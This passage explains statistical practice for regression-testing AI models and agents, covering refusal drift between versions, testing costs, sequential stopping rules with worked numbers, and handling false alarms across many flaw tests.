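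A fix that relies on a model's tendency to refuse may weaken when a new model replaces it. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that updated GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer default refusals than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model gave more. A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. In *Test Before You Deploy*, code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspected a silent infrastructure change, but one pass and one failure could also be due to chance.

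The tests have to cover the right behaviour. In April 2026, after several weeks of testing revealed no problem, Anthropic told its coding assistant, Claude Code, to keep its messages short. Users complained about the quality of its work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

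Repeated testing can be expensive. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) calculates that detecting a ten-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. Checking fifty scenarios therefore takes 5,000 runs, which cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per complex run. Simpler tests are far cheaper. The 7,605 runs in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227, or about three cents each.

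The shop can save money by ending the test as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose it wants to know whether its failure rate is still 7% or has fallen to 1%, with about a 5% chance of error either way. It starts a score at zero, adds ln(0.99/0.93), or 0.063, for each clean attempt, and subtracts ln 7, or 1.95, for each failure. It accepts the repair if the score reaches +2.94 and rejects it if the score reaches −2.94. With no failures, the shop accepts the repair after 48 attempts. Two failures in the first 17 attempts are enough to reject it. Until the score reaches a limit, the result is inconclusive, which Bhardwaj treats as a third verdict alongside pass and fail.

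This method cut the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments, which would bring the cost of the large check down to between $5,500 and $16,500. But a pass after 48 attempts shows only that a rate of 1% fits the results better than a rate of 7%. Showing that the rate is below 1% still takes 299 attempts without the flaw appearing.

Bhardwaj also reuses recorded runs at no extra cost, but these can't show whether a new model has brought back an old flaw, because the old model produced them.

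Testing many flaws at once creates false alarms. Suppose a developer tests for 100 old flaws, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. If an update brings none of them back, the developer should expect five false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.4%. If three flaws have returned and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a returned flaw, there will be on average 2.4 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so about two thirds of the alarms will be false.

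The developer could divide the 5% by the number of tests and require a p-value below 0.0005, a method called the Bonferroni correction. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but with the same number of attempts, the chance of detecting each flaw that has returned falls from 80% to about 21%.

Rerunning only the flagged tests, with new attempts, is usually better. On average, 1.9 of the correct alarms and 0.2 of the false ones would remain, and this would take about seven extra tests. Each returned flaw has a 64% chance of being detected in both rounds, which the developer can raise by making more attempts in the second. The developer should also read the flagged answers. If one contains a real customer's order, the flaw is back, and the developer needs no further statistics to justify a repair.

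If 30 alarms appear at once, the developer should check the grader and the test accounts before concluding that 30 flaws have returned.
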